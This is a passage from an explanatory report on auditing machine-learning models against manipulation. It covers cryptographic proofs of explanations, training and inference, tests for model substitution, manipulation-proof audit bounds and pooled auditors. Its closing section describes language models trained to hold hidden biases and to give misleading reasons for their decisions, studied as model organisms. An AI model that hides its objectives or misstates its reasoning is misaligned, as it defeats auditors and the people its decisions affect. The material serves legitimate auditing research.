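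Yadav and colleagues also tested BorderLIME, a variant for applicants far from the border between approval and refusal. All the perturbed inputs around such an applicant may get the same decision, so LIME has no difference to explain. BorderLIME searches outward from the applicant in several random directions until the decision changes, then explains the nearest point where it did. The owner has to prove these steps too. The table shows the version they consider most practical, with bell-shaped sampling and no distance weights.

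| Model and method | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, LIME | 1.17 min | 0.11 s | 10.4 KB |
| Network, BorderLIME | 4.85 min | 0.30 s | 18.3 KB |
| Forest, LIME | 2.02 min | 0.14 s | 16.2 KB |
| Forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 min | 0.44 s | 17.3 KB |

At 1.17 minutes each, proofs for 300 explanations would take just under six hours, which is practical for an audit. But each explanation used only 300 perturbed inputs. Explanations matched the model better with 5,000, the number Carmichael and Scheirer used. Yadav and colleagues don't report proving times for 5,000 inputs, but if proving time grew in proportion, each proof would take about 20 minutes. The networks were also tiny by commercial standards, and converting their weights to the fixed-point numbers that proofs require lowered accuracy by about 1%.

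### Correct explanations that mislead

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof can't prevent an owner from training a model to produce harmless explanations while making biased decisions. The owner would commit to that model and run LIME honestly, and every proof would be valid.

An explanation can also mislead when nobody has manipulated anything. Suppose the toy lender replaces its formula with a decision tree that treats applicants differently depending on whether their group value is above or below 0.5. ExpProof's uniform sampling moves each feature by at most 0.2, so the perturbed inputs for an applicant with a group value of 1 have group values between 0.8 and 1.2, all above 0.5. LIME therefore detects no effect of group, and the owner can prove that it followed the procedure exactly. The settings cause this error, so the auditor should choose them before the owner generates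 any proofs.

Perturbed inputs of this kind are artificial, so a model may also treat them differently from real applications, and the proof would still verify those decisions. Commitments and proofs do fix one weakness of CAD-Detect, which misses an owner who recognises the auditor's account and returns fair decisions to it. If every answer comes with a proof that it depends only on the committed weights and the application, the owner can't change the answer based on who is asking, although the model could still treat an unusual application differently.

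The auditor also has to trust the proving software. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers that wrap around after reaching a maximum, like the hours on a clock, so a false equation can look true unless the system also limits the size of every number. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier proofs of training and inference had gaps of this kind. An auditor should treat a new proof system as unverified until independent cryptographers have examined it.

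### Proofs of training

If an owner could train a model specifically to produce harmless explanations, the natural next step is to make it prove how it trained the model. Melissaris and colleagues do this for XGBoost, a widely used program that builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The owner commits to a model M and a dataset D and proves that

M = Train(D)

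where Train is the public XGBoost procedure. This rules out a hand-built model, and also one trained with an extra term that rewards harmless explanations, because the public procedure contains no such term.

Like ExpProof, ZKBoost checks a finished result instead of repeating the work that produced it. Ordinary training builds each tree from the top down, after the earlier trees are finished. ZKBoost starts with all the trees finished, so it can check many of them in parallel. It runs every training record through the trees, then works back from the leaves to the root, checking that each split was the best available and that each leaf has the right value. Its version of XGBoost, which avoids floating-point numbers, came within 1% of the standard version's accuracy.

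Researchers have also proved the training of neural networks, though mostly small ones. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves one training step of a network with 10 million parameters, on a batch of 64 images, in less than a second. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers language models of up to 13 billion parameters, and reports that for the largest, proving takes about 131 seconds and the commitment roughly half an hour. However, these figures are for a single challenge of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), while training a language model involves billions of tokens or more. Scaramuzza and colleagues' survey found that most research on proofs for machine learning concerns predictions, and that training and data preparation remain underexplored.

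A proof of training shows that the model came from the committed data, but the owner chose that data. If the toy lender trains on past decisions that penalised the second group, a model trained honestly will reproduce the penalty. Melissaris and colleagues suggest combining their proof with proofs about the dataset, for example that it came from an approved source such as a census. A lender's own records may have no such source. Someone would then have to sign each record when it was created, or compare a sample with applicants' own copies.

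### Proofs of fairness

Another approach is to prove a property of the model directly. FairProof, an earlier system from Yadav and others, proves individual fairness, meaning that the model treats similar people alike. *OATH* (2024) proves group fairness, such as a small demographic parity gap, for any model that produces a score, if a way to prove its predictions already exists. The owner proves its answers to customers as it gives them, and an auditor later verifies some of these proofs. The number the auditor must verify hardly grows with the total. OATH handles networks with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times as many as ExpProof's. *FairZK* (2025) reports proofs 96 to 161 times faster than OATH's in the cases it tested.

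A proof of group fairness lets an owner show the size of a gap without revealing its model, but the gap still depends on the cases used to measure it. Luck and colleagues found that an owner who knows the audit data before finalising its model can earn a valid certificate even if the model behaves very differently on other data. One such model was over 99% accurate on the audit data and under 30% accurate on fresh data from the same source. The commitment does not prevent this, because the certified model is the one in use. A proof of training does not prevent it either, because the owner also controls the training data. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification systems and found six at least partly vulnerable. FairProof and OATH were not among the six, but both require checks to continue while the model is in service.

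The problem is easy to fix if the owner commits to its model and training data and the auditor then draws the test cases independently of both. Luck and colleagues prove that a model which passes under these conditions also has the certified property for new cases from the same population, up to a small error. Public benchmarks don't meet these conditions, and neither does a test set the owner has seen in an earlier audit. An auditor who returns every year therefore needs new cases each time.

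Even then, a group fairness certificate covers the decisions, not the reasons for them. Applicants may also change, so a lender certified on last year's applicants could have a larger gap between groups this year with the same model.

### Linking the certificate to the model in use

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes packaging a model's test results with proofs that a particular model produced them, so that users needn't trust the developer's claims. This is useful only if users can tell that the same model is answering their queries.

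A proof for each decision is the strongest way to bind the owner to the audited model. Luck and colleagues describe an insurer that publishes a commitment to its audited model, possibly signed by the auditor, and proves to every customer that the committed model decided their claim. For a small model, ExpProof proves 301 predictions and a fitted explanation in about a minute, so proving a single prediction should take no longer.

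Trusted hardware is a weaker option than cryptographic proof, but it needs less computation because the model runs as ordinary software, without a proof of each step. Some processors have a sealed area whose contents even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read or change. In a process called attestation, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the program and model loaded there and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. An auditor can run tests in the sealed area, record the fingerprint and later ask the live service for a signed fingerprint to compare. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running whole audits in the sealed area, so that the auditor doesn't see the model and the owner doesn't see the tests.

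The auditor has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, as *Attestable Audits* acknowledges, and researchers have published attacks on such hardware. The risk is greater in an audit than in ordinary cloud computing, where customers mainly worry about outsiders, because the model owner has a motive to cheat and may have the machine in its own building. Auditors can reduce the risk by having an independent data centre run the hardware.

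If the owner offers neither proofs nor attestation, the auditor can test statistically whether the service still behaves like the audited model. For a lender with fixed rules, the auditor can simply compare decisions. Language models are harder to test because they usually generate words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) assumes the auditor has a copy of the expected model. The auditor can score each answer numerically and rank the service's answer among, say, 99 answers from the copy. If both models are the same, every rank from 1 to 100 is equally likely. If the service's answers rank near the top or bottom too often over many questions, the models differ.

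The test becomes less sensitive if the owner sends only some requests to another model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that tests based on the text of answers withstand some forms of evasion but not others, and that the probabilities the model assigns to its words give stronger guarantees where the service reveals them. The newest test, from *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), detects a service that substitutes another model for 10% of requests. It needs a few hundred requests, which cost a few cents, and a few minutes on a graphics processor. It is designed to tolerate harmless variation between honest services and met its criterion for false alarms on all 26 ordinary honest services.

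A substitution rate of 1% would be much harder to detect. A few hundred requests would probably include some substituted answers, but because answers vary even without substitution, a few odd ones wouldn't prove that the owner had switched models. When the expected model's weights are secret, an auditor needs a copy from the owner to run the rank test. These tests suit routine monitoring by customers of published models, but they don't bind the owner to one model.

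### Proofs for large language models

Proving which language model produced a reply became much faster in 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a research prototype that proves that a committed model produced a given reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick on a single H100, a common data-centre graphics processor. Llama 4 Maverick is a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

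*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a second new system, tested on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The table compares both new systems with zkLLM (2024). The figures for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

| System | Model | Proved in one go | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Weights stay secret |
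|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | one inference | 388 s | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s | yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 tokens | about 9 s (average over a batch) | 18.8 MB | 17 s | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s | no |

These figures come from the systems' developers or others testing on their own hardware, so small differences mean little. Proving time also varies greatly with the software. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) took 526 seconds on ordinary processors to prove 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with under a billion parameters.

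Generating a proof still takes much more computing time than generating the answer. FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the same tokens. Sable's proofs also reveal some information about the model. Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, and therefore recommends Sable only for models with published weights.

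Both systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, because a proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer. Language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, whose results can change slightly with the hardware or with the number of requests processed together. The converted version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. On two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, the converted versions of two newer Qwen models stayed within two percentage points of the originals. Since the proofs cover only the converted version, an auditor should test that version, and the owner has to serve it to customers.

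Infobae reports that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and only models that generate text without randomness. According to Solberg, its default setting checks one token per proof, and an optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. Sable covers whole replies, including random word choice.

### Can an owner prove an explanation at this scale?

Nobody seems to have built ExpProof for a large language model, but the published figures allow an estimate. Suppose a bank uses such a model to read loan applications of up to 1,024 tokens and answer "approve" or "refuse". LIME would create 300 variants of an application by removing different words, then run the model on each. Including the original, that makes 301 predictions. Since each answer is a single word, FlashProve's default setting would be enough.

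At 110 tokens per second, proving the 301 predictions would take about 47 minutes on one H100. The proofs would fill 5.7 GB, and checking them one by one would take about 85 minutes. With 5,000 variants, proving would take nearly 13 hours. Sable would need about five hours for 301 applications of 4,096 tokens each. Proofs of the sampling and fitting would add comparatively little.

Proved explanations are therefore feasible for a sample of decisions, but require far too much computation to produce for every one. An audit of 300 explanations would occupy one H100 for almost ten days, or ten H100s for a day. Proving an explanation for every decision would take more than 20,000 times as much computation as making the decisions alone. A gradient explanation might take much less computation to prove because it requires only one forward and one backward pass through the model. The zkDL system proves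 both passes for a small network, but FlashProve and Sable prove only the forward pass.

A proved LIME explanation would also have all the weaknesses of LIME. In the same 47 minutes of proving, the auditor could instead pick 300 of the bank's past decisions at random and demand a proof that the committed model made each one. If the bank had used another model for 1% of its decisions, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those decisions. The bank could produce a valid proof for that decision only if the committed model happened to give the same answer. Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* also paid particular attention to proving which version of a model is running, which they judged achievable with current methods.

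## Testing outcomes instead of explanations

An auditor can also judge the decisions directly instead of relying on explanations. A refusal harms an applicant equally whatever the stated reason, and a pattern of decisions is harder to fake than a reason. An owner may only have to change the random seed or the reference data to get a harmless explanation. But the toy lender would have to reverse at least 100 of its 1,000 decisions to close its gap of 0.20, for example by approving 100 more applicants from the second group, some of whom might not repay.

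Counting decisions also avoids disputes over which explanation method is right, because two auditors with the same list of decisions will get the same gap in outcomes.

A lender that recognises an auditor's query can answer "approve" without lending anyone money. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) calls demographic parity the easiest fairness measure to manipulate, because it depends only on how many answers are favourable, not on whether they are correct. The paper adds that current practice requires regulators to announce an audit in advance. It cites two research projects with Meta as examples of audited behaviour that did not match real behaviour. In one, researchers found inconsistencies in data the company had supplied. In the other, critics reported that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during the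 study. Neither example proves that Meta intended to mislead the researchers.

An owner can cheat on an outcome test by giving the auditor different answers than customers get, or by answering honestly and changing the model afterwards.

### What a manipulation-proof audit guarantees

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider an owner who changes the model after the audit. The auditor knows only how the model decided the audited cases, so the owner can switch to any model that decides them the same way, and repeating the audit's queries would not reveal the change. An audit is manipulation-proof if its estimate of the gap stays nearly right for all of these models.

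Write H for the set of models the owner might use, h* for the model in use during the audit, and S for the cases the auditor queried. The models in H that agree with h* on every case in S form the version space, H(h*, S). If μ(h) is the demographic parity gap of model h and μ̂ is the auditor's estimate, the audit is ε-manipulation-proof when

max |μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε, over all h in H(h*, S)

The diameter of the version space is the difference between the largest and smallest gap in it. The auditor's best estimate is the midpoint of the two, so the audit can stop once the diameter is at most 2ε.

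The number of queries the auditor needs depends heavily on H. Suppose the auditor knows that the lender ranks its 1,000 applicants by a published credit score and approves everyone above some cut-off. Each query about the applicant in the middle of the remaining range rules out about half of the remaining cut-offs, so ten queries always find the right one. The auditor then knows all 1,000 decisions. The lender can't change any of them without contradicting an earlier answer or using a different kind of model.

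Yan and Zhang give an example at the other extreme. One group has a single type of applicant, whom every model refuses. The other has n equally common types, and a model may approve or refuse each type independently. The gap is therefore the share of the n types that the model approves, and the auditor wants to know it to within 0.25. For a plain estimate, 24 random queries are enough to reach that accuracy with 90% probability, however large n is.

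The small random sample measures the current model well enough, but it barely limits which model the owner can switch to afterwards, so a manipulation-proof estimate takes far more queries. Suppose the model refuses everyone. If the auditor has queried fewer than half of the types, the owner can switch to a model that approves all the others, and the gap jumps from 0 to more than 0.5. No single estimate is within 0.25 of both values. The auditor therefore has to query at least half of the types, which for n = 1,000,000 means 500,000 queries instead of 24.

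Between these extremes, the auditor can save queries by choosing each one in the light of earlier answers. For any set V of models that are still possible, Yan and Zhang define the number of queries needed in the worst case as

Cost(V) = 0 if the diameter of V is at most 2ε

Cost(V) = 1 + minₓ max_y Cost(V[x, y]) otherwise

where V[x, y] contains the models in V that give the answer y to the query x. The auditor picks the query that leaves the least work, on the assumption that the answer will be the least helpful one possible. No strategy without an element of chance needs fewer queries in the worst case. Unfortunately, finding this strategy is computationally intractable for large sets of models, and under a standard assumption in complexity theory, so is approximating its cost closely.

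Yan and Zhang therefore propose a more practical method. The auditor guesses a model that fits the answers so far, chooses cases that would pin down the gap if the guess were right, and queries them. If all the answers match the guess, the audit is finished. Otherwise the auditor uses the mismatch to improve the guess and repeats the process. In their experiments, this method left a smaller diameter than random sampling with the same number of queries. But the auditor has to train many models of the same kind as the owner's, and the experiments used only linear models on small datasets.

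### Why flexible models defeat clever questions

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, show that clever questions stop helping when the owner's model is flexible enough. If a model can produce any pattern of decisions, the answer about one applicant reveals nothing about the next. The diameter is then

2 − (share of the first group queried + share of the second group queried)

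The diameter doesn't depend on the owner's answers or on which members of each group the auditor picked. If the auditor queries 50 of the toy lender's 500 applicants in each group, the diameter is 2 − (0.10 + 0.10) = 1.8. The gap, which is negative when it favours the second group, can only range from −1 to 1, a width of 2, so the audit has ruled out just a tenth of the range.

The auditor can still choose how many queries to make in each group. With groups of 300 and 700, splitting 100 queries in proportion to group size leaves a diameter of 1.8, while making all 100 in the smaller group leaves 1.67, because each member is a larger share of that group. A random draw with a quota for each group achieves either figure, so no strategy does better than random sampling with the right quotas.

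The same formula applies when the auditor doesn't know what type of model the owner uses, because any pattern of decisions is then possible. Any saving over random sampling therefore depends on knowing the model type, and for that the auditor usually has to rely on the owner's claim.

Godinot and colleagues illustrate the effect of flexibility with a model that memorises a limited number of decisions. For the lender, this could be a list of names to approve, with everyone else refused. Suppose each group has 500 applicants, the auditor queries 50 from each, and the lender refuses all 100. If the list can hold only 50 names, the lender can later move the gap in approval rates by at most 0.10 in either direction, by giving all 50 places to one group. If it can hold 450 or more, the lender can move the gap by up to 0.90, as far as a model with no limit could.

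Most real models can't produce every pattern of decisions. Godinot and colleagues therefore extend the result to models that can reproduce any answers on the audited cases and still predict well on the others, as large neural networks often do. The model must also be able to predict group membership with few errors, which is easy if the application form includes that information. The extension gives a lower bound on the diameter that is the same for every strategy with the same quotas. They conclude that auditors can't examine the large models now in use more efficiently than by random sampling. A shared lower bound doesn't quite prove this, because a clever strategy might come closer to the bound than random sampling does.

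Their experiments support the general tendency. They used data on 395 students, the COMPAS defendants, and about 22,000 census records. On each dataset, they tried four kinds of model, from linear models to gradient-boosted trees (large collections of small decision trees), with 500 combinations of settings in total, and queried a random 10% of the records. They measured a model's flexibility by how well it could fit random labels. The average diameter rose with flexibility on all three datasets, and came close to its maximum for the most flexible models on the student and census data. Linear models on the two larger datasets left the owner very little room to manipulate the audit. On the student data, even simple models were hard to audit because they could fit most patterns.

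A manipulation-proof audit can therefore be meaningful when a lender uses a short points formula and the auditor can verify this, but probably not when the lender uses a large collection of decision trees.

### How far the gap could widen afterwards

The diameter also includes changes that would help the disadvantaged group, but a regulator mainly wants to know how much worse the existing gap could become. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate this. Let N be the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap, which are the refusals in the favoured group and the approvals in the other. If the auditor checks B cases and the larger group has s_max members, the owner can later increase the gap by at least

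max{(N − B) / s_max, 0}

When the groups are equally large, this is exactly the rise that remains possible after the best choice of cases.

The toy lender refused 200 applicants from the first group and approved 200 from the second, so N = 400 and s_max = 500. If the auditor checks 100 cases, the gap can rise by at least (400 − 100) / 500 = 0.60, from 0.20 to 0.80. If the auditor checks 350, the gap can still rise by 0.10.

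These figures are optimistic because they apply only if every case the auditor checks is one of the 400. The auditor can't know which cases those are until the lender has answered. In a random sample, only about 40% of the cases would be among the 400, and checking the rest would do nothing to prevent a rise.

| Cases checked, out of 1,000 | Possible rise, best choice of cases | Possible rise, random cases |
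|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 350 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 875 | 0 | 0.10 |

The best choice of cases would also be useless for estimating the current gap, because it would contain only refusals from the first group and only approvals from the second. Verma and colleagues therefore also consider an auditor whose sample must show roughly the true gap. For 100 cases, half from each group, and a tolerance of 0.05, they put the possible rise at 0.675 or more. But their calculation uses only the size of the gap, so it allows a sample in which the gap favours the wrong group. If the sample must also favour the right group, the possible rise is about 0.715, nearly the same as for random cases.

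These calculations assume that the owner has unlimited model capacity, so it can deploy any pattern of decisions that agrees with the audited cases, and that its only aim is to widen the gap. Most lenders have other aims. After a rise of 0.72, the toy lender would approve 96% of the first group and 4% of the second, lending to many people who can't repay and turning away many who can. In experiments with logistic regression and a small neural network, Verma and colleagues found rises consistently below the theoretical minimum. On COMPAS, checking more than about 50 cases left a logistic regression very little room to widen the gap. The theorem therefore describes what an audit fails to rule out, but not how likely it is.

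A binding commitment removes this freedom. If the owner commits to its model before the auditor picks the cases, and later proves that each decision came from that model, the version space contains only one model. The model's flexibility then no longer matters, and the auditor needn't know what kind of model it is. Ordinary random sampling is enough, and the auditor can reduce the remaining sampling error by checking more cases.

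### Checking the owner's answers

Without such proofs, an owner can also give the auditor false answers during the audit. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose including cases whose right answers the auditor already knows. The auditor then checks whether the owner's answers show a gap and whether they disagree with the known answers more often than a set threshold. An owner that changes its answers to look fair will usually make more mistakes.

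Suppose the auditor sends the toy lender 50 applications from each group, and the lender's real model would approve 30 from one group and 20 from the other. To show no gap, the lender has to change 10 of the 100 answers. Suppose also that its real decisions disagree with the auditor's known answers in 15% of cases. If the lender picks the 10 changes at random, about 8.5 of them will turn a correct answer into a wrong one and 1.5 will do the reverse, so the share of wrong answers rises from 15% to about 22%. The auditor would notice this with an error threshold of 20% but not with one of 25%.

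The auditor has to keep the known answers secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an owner who knows which sets of answers the auditor would accept can always pick one that also looks fair, if such a set exists. An auditor who relies on a public dataset is therefore easy to deceive.

Even with secrecy, the auditor cannot detect the manipulation if the known answers show no gap between the groups, because an owner that changes its answers to close the gap moves them no further from the known answers. Detection works best when the known answers show a large gap and the threshold is strict.

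To see how much an owner could hide, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated audits of two models that predict employment from census data and two that classify photographs of celebrities. They treated ordinary methods for repairing unfair models as methods of manipulation, since both try to close a gap while changing as few answers as possible. The simulated owner could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. They then set the threshold at the error rate of the most accurate model they could train for the task, and ran audits of 100 to 5,000 cases. The amount the owner could hide fell to zero for only one of the four models, which judged whether a person was smiling. Models make few errors on that task, so the threshold could be strict. With the other three, the owner could still hide some of the gap among ordinary errors, even in the largest audits.

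An honest owner whose model is slightly less accurate than the best one would also exceed the threshold. In lending, nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the auditor has no reliable way to check refusals. The auditor could use past lending decisions instead, but they may reflect the same discrimination. As Garcia Bourrée and colleagues acknowledge, a one-time check also does not stop the owner from changing the model afterwards.

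The auditor can also compare answers from two sources that use the same model. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention earlier work that does this with an additional interface to the model. For the lender, the second source could be the letters that real applicants received. Suppose the auditor has letters for 30 of its 100 applications, and the lender changes 10 of the 100 answers without knowing which ones the auditor can check. There is about a 98% chance that at least one changed answer is among the 30. A single mismatch doesn't prove deceit, because the lender may have updated its model since it sent the letter. The comparison fails if the lender can tell which applications came from real customers, since it can answer those truthfully and change only the others. It also fails if the lender controls both sources and changes them in the same way.

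### Pooling several auditors

A single auditor often lacks enough realistic cases. Hospitals, employers and civil-society organisations may each hold some, but privacy law may prevent them from sharing the records. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for several auditors to audit a language model together without exchanging cases. Each auditor sends the others four numbers: how many queries it made about each of two groups, and how many queries in each group got a positive decision. Adding these counts gives the same result as one auditor would get with all the cases.

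Averaging the auditors' separate results can be badly wrong. Suppose one auditor sees approval rates of 60% in both groups, among 90 applicants from the first group and 10 from the second. Another sees rates of 20% in both groups, among 10 applicants from the first and 90 from the second. Neither finds a gap, but the combined approval rates are 56% and 24%, a gap of 32 percentage points.

Pooling gives the owner a new way to manipulate the audit, because an auditor who secretly works for the owner can report invented counts. In one experiment, 20 honest auditors audited a model with a true gap of about 0.23, and each auditor reported once. Two dishonest auditors were enough to bring the estimate below 0.05, the level that Biswas and colleagues counted as fair.

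Their system, Auditopus, therefore runs in many rounds, with 300 queries per auditor in each. An honest auditor draws its queries from the same collection every time, so its counts should vary only by chance. The others compare each new report with that auditor's earlier ones. If the report is S standard deviations away from what they expect, it gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + S)²

A report three standard deviations off has a sixteenth of the normal weight. S can't exceed 8, so no report loses all influence.

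Biswas and colleagues tested Auditopus on Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta language model, using it to identify people's occupations from their biographies. They compared Auditopus with two standard defences against false reports, the median and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. The table shows how often an unfair model passed as fair, averaged over runs with 20 honest auditors and 1 to 19 dishonest ones.

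| True gap | No defence | Median | Trimmed mean | Auditopus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 97% | 46% | 71% | 0% |
| 0.06 | 100% | 20% | 53% | 9% |
| All three | 97% | 24% | 41% | 3% |

The median and the trimmed mean do worse overall because they reduce the influence of any auditor with unusual results, including honest auditors whose cases are unusual. Auditopus is least reliable when a model's true gap is only just above the limit, since a small error can change the verdict. With 19 dishonest auditors, such a model passed in 20% of runs.

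These results depend on several conditions. Someone has to vet the auditors, or the owner could enrol dozens of its own. The honest auditors' cases must together represent the people the model serves. The results also assume that the dishonest auditors don't coordinate and that the owner can't distinguish auditors' queries from ordinary ones. Otherwise, the owner could send false answers to all the auditors, and the honest ones would report them.

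The dishonest auditors in the experiments also adjust their reports in response to the honest ones, which is how the system detects them. An auditor who reported the same false rates in every round would look consistent, and might even get more weight than the honest auditors, whose counts vary by chance. Biswas and colleagues argue that such an auditor could no longer cancel out honest reports as they arrive. But the owner already knows its model's true gap, so a dishonest auditor may not need to react to those reports.

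### What explanations still add

Even an exact count doesn't show why a gap exists, which a regulator has to know before it can tell the lender what to change. The count also doesn't show how the lender would treat an applicant unlike anyone in the sample.

An auditor can use decisions alone to test whether group affects the outcome, by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in group. *XAudit* calls a feature sensitive if changing only that feature can change the decision. For any kind of model, if at least 1% of all possible pairs would receive different decisions, the auditor needs about 300 random pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one such pair.

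One query can be enough to audit a model if the explanation is truthful. *XAudit* proves this for linear classifiers when the explanation is the closest input that would get the opposite decision. The shortest path to the cut-off changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so the explanation changes a feature only if the model uses it. The toy lender's refused applicant has an income of 48 and debts of 11. The closest application that gets the loan has an income of 48.02, debts of 10.95 and a group value of 0.51. The applicant can't use this explanation, because nobody has a group value of 0.51, but the auditor can see from it that the model uses group and gives it ten times the weight of debt.

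The method fails if the owner gives a more convenient counterfactual instead of the closest one. The lender can truthfully say that an income of 58 would have been enough. That counterfactual changes only income, so an auditor who accepted it as the closest would conclude that the model ignores group. One more query would expose the error, because the same application from the first group gets the loan and differs from the original by 1 unit instead of 10. The proof also assumes that the auditor knows the model is linear.

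Other explanations save the auditor fewer queries. For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path of tests that led to the decision. The auditor can change one answer on the path to explore another branch, and continue until the protected attribute appears or no branches are left. In the worst case, this takes about as many queries as the tree has nodes. Anchors, which describe a region where the decision stays the same, may not help at all in the worst case, because an accurate anchor can extend only away from the cut-off and give no information about where the cut-off is.

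Truthful explanations also limit what the owner can do later. In *XAudit*'s general method, the auditor keeps only the models that agree with both the answers and the explanations received so far. This set of models, called the version space, can be smaller than the set the answers alone would leave. If a regulator holds the lender to its explanations as well as its decisions, the lender has fewer models to switch to after the audit, and the auditor can infer more about applicants who were not in the sample.

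Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, try to obtain some of this information without asking the owner for explanations. Instead of reconstructing the model, their auditor learns a "bias probe", a function that compares how the model treats members of different groups. The probe estimates the largest gap between any two groups, records which group is ahead, and identifies the kinds of cases where the gap is large or small. For the lender, it might show that most of the gap arises among applicants with high debts. The auditor would then know where to look for the cause, but not what it is. A version designed for dishonest owners tolerates some false answers, as long as the chance that the owner corrupts any one comparison stays below one half. An owner that recognises the auditor's queries can corrupt comparisons more often than that.

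## Auditing language models that may hide their objectives

In the audits described so far, only the owner had a reason to distort the evidence. A language model's own behaviour can also distort it, because training can produce a hidden objective, which is a goal or tendency that the model does not disclose when asked. The owner may not know about this objective or have intended it.

Suppose a bank replaces the toy lender's formula with a language model that reads applications, decides on them and writes the refusal letters. LIME and SHAP use separate software to compute their scores, but if the bank asks the language model why it refused someone, the explanation comes from the model under audit. If training rewarded the model both for favouring one group and for denying that it does so, its stated reasons will be wrong in the cases the auditor cares about.

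The safeguards against a strategic owner aren't enough to find a language model's hidden objectives. A commitment fixes the model's weights, and a proof can show that those weights produced a particular letter, but neither reveals what the model will do in a situation nobody has tried. The auditor also has to work out what to ask, whereas a fairness audit starts from a known question, such as whether group affects the decision. Access may be easier to get, because a developer often wants to find its model's hidden objectives as much as the auditor does, and may hand over weights and training data that a bank with something to hide would withhold.

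### What a model's stated reasons are worth

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can read this as an explanation. Anthropic reported in 2025 that such models do not always describe their reasoning accurately, and training can make written reasoning even less informative.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, measured how much an auditor gains or loses by relying on stated reasons. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed fields. Each copy followed a random decision tree that used one to four of the fields. A third of the copies learned to give the true rule as their reason, a third learned to confidently give a reason that named only irrelevant fields, and a third were not trained to give reasons.

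An auditing program built from two larger language models received ten of the audited model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. In some runs it also received the model's stated reasons or the output of one interpretability tool. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

| Evidence besides the ten decisions | True reasons | No training in reasons | Misleading reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
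| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Stated reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

True reasons from the model helped more than any tool, and misleading ones were slightly worse than no reasons. Gradients and relevance patching, a related attribution method, added roughly three to six percentage points whatever reason the model gave. The other tools did not reliably help. One of them, the logit lens, translates a middle layer's activations into words. Almost half the variation in its scores depended on which field it was scoring, and only about 2% depended on whether the rule used that field, compared with 56% for relevance patching.

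Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let D be the decisions the auditor has seen, V the stated reason, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc is the best accuracy that an auditor could achieve with the evidence in brackets, then

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision beyond what the auditor already knows. If the stated reason gives away the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can improve on it. A study in which an interpretability tool uncovers a hidden behaviour is therefore weak evidence for the tool unless the researchers also tried asking the model.

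The gains in *Pando* are also modest because, when the reasons were misleading, a simple program did practically as well as relevance patching without looking inside the models. The program assumed that each model followed a small decision tree, and it got 78.5% right. An auditor of a real language model seldom knows what form the model's rule takes.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found a similar dependence on written reasoning in a more realistic task. (A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given an unwanted behaviour so they can study it.) They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with a bias based on the patient's sex, age or race, for example towards lower doses for Asian patients. The training covered only the answers, so the models' written reasoning was not trained to hide or reveal the bias. An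 auditing agent, a language model that plans and runs its own tests, then investigated 163 versions. Without tools for inspecting the models' internals, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias. An auditor can therefore learn a lot from written reasoning that reveals a bias, but can't tell from the reasoning alone whether it leaves one out.

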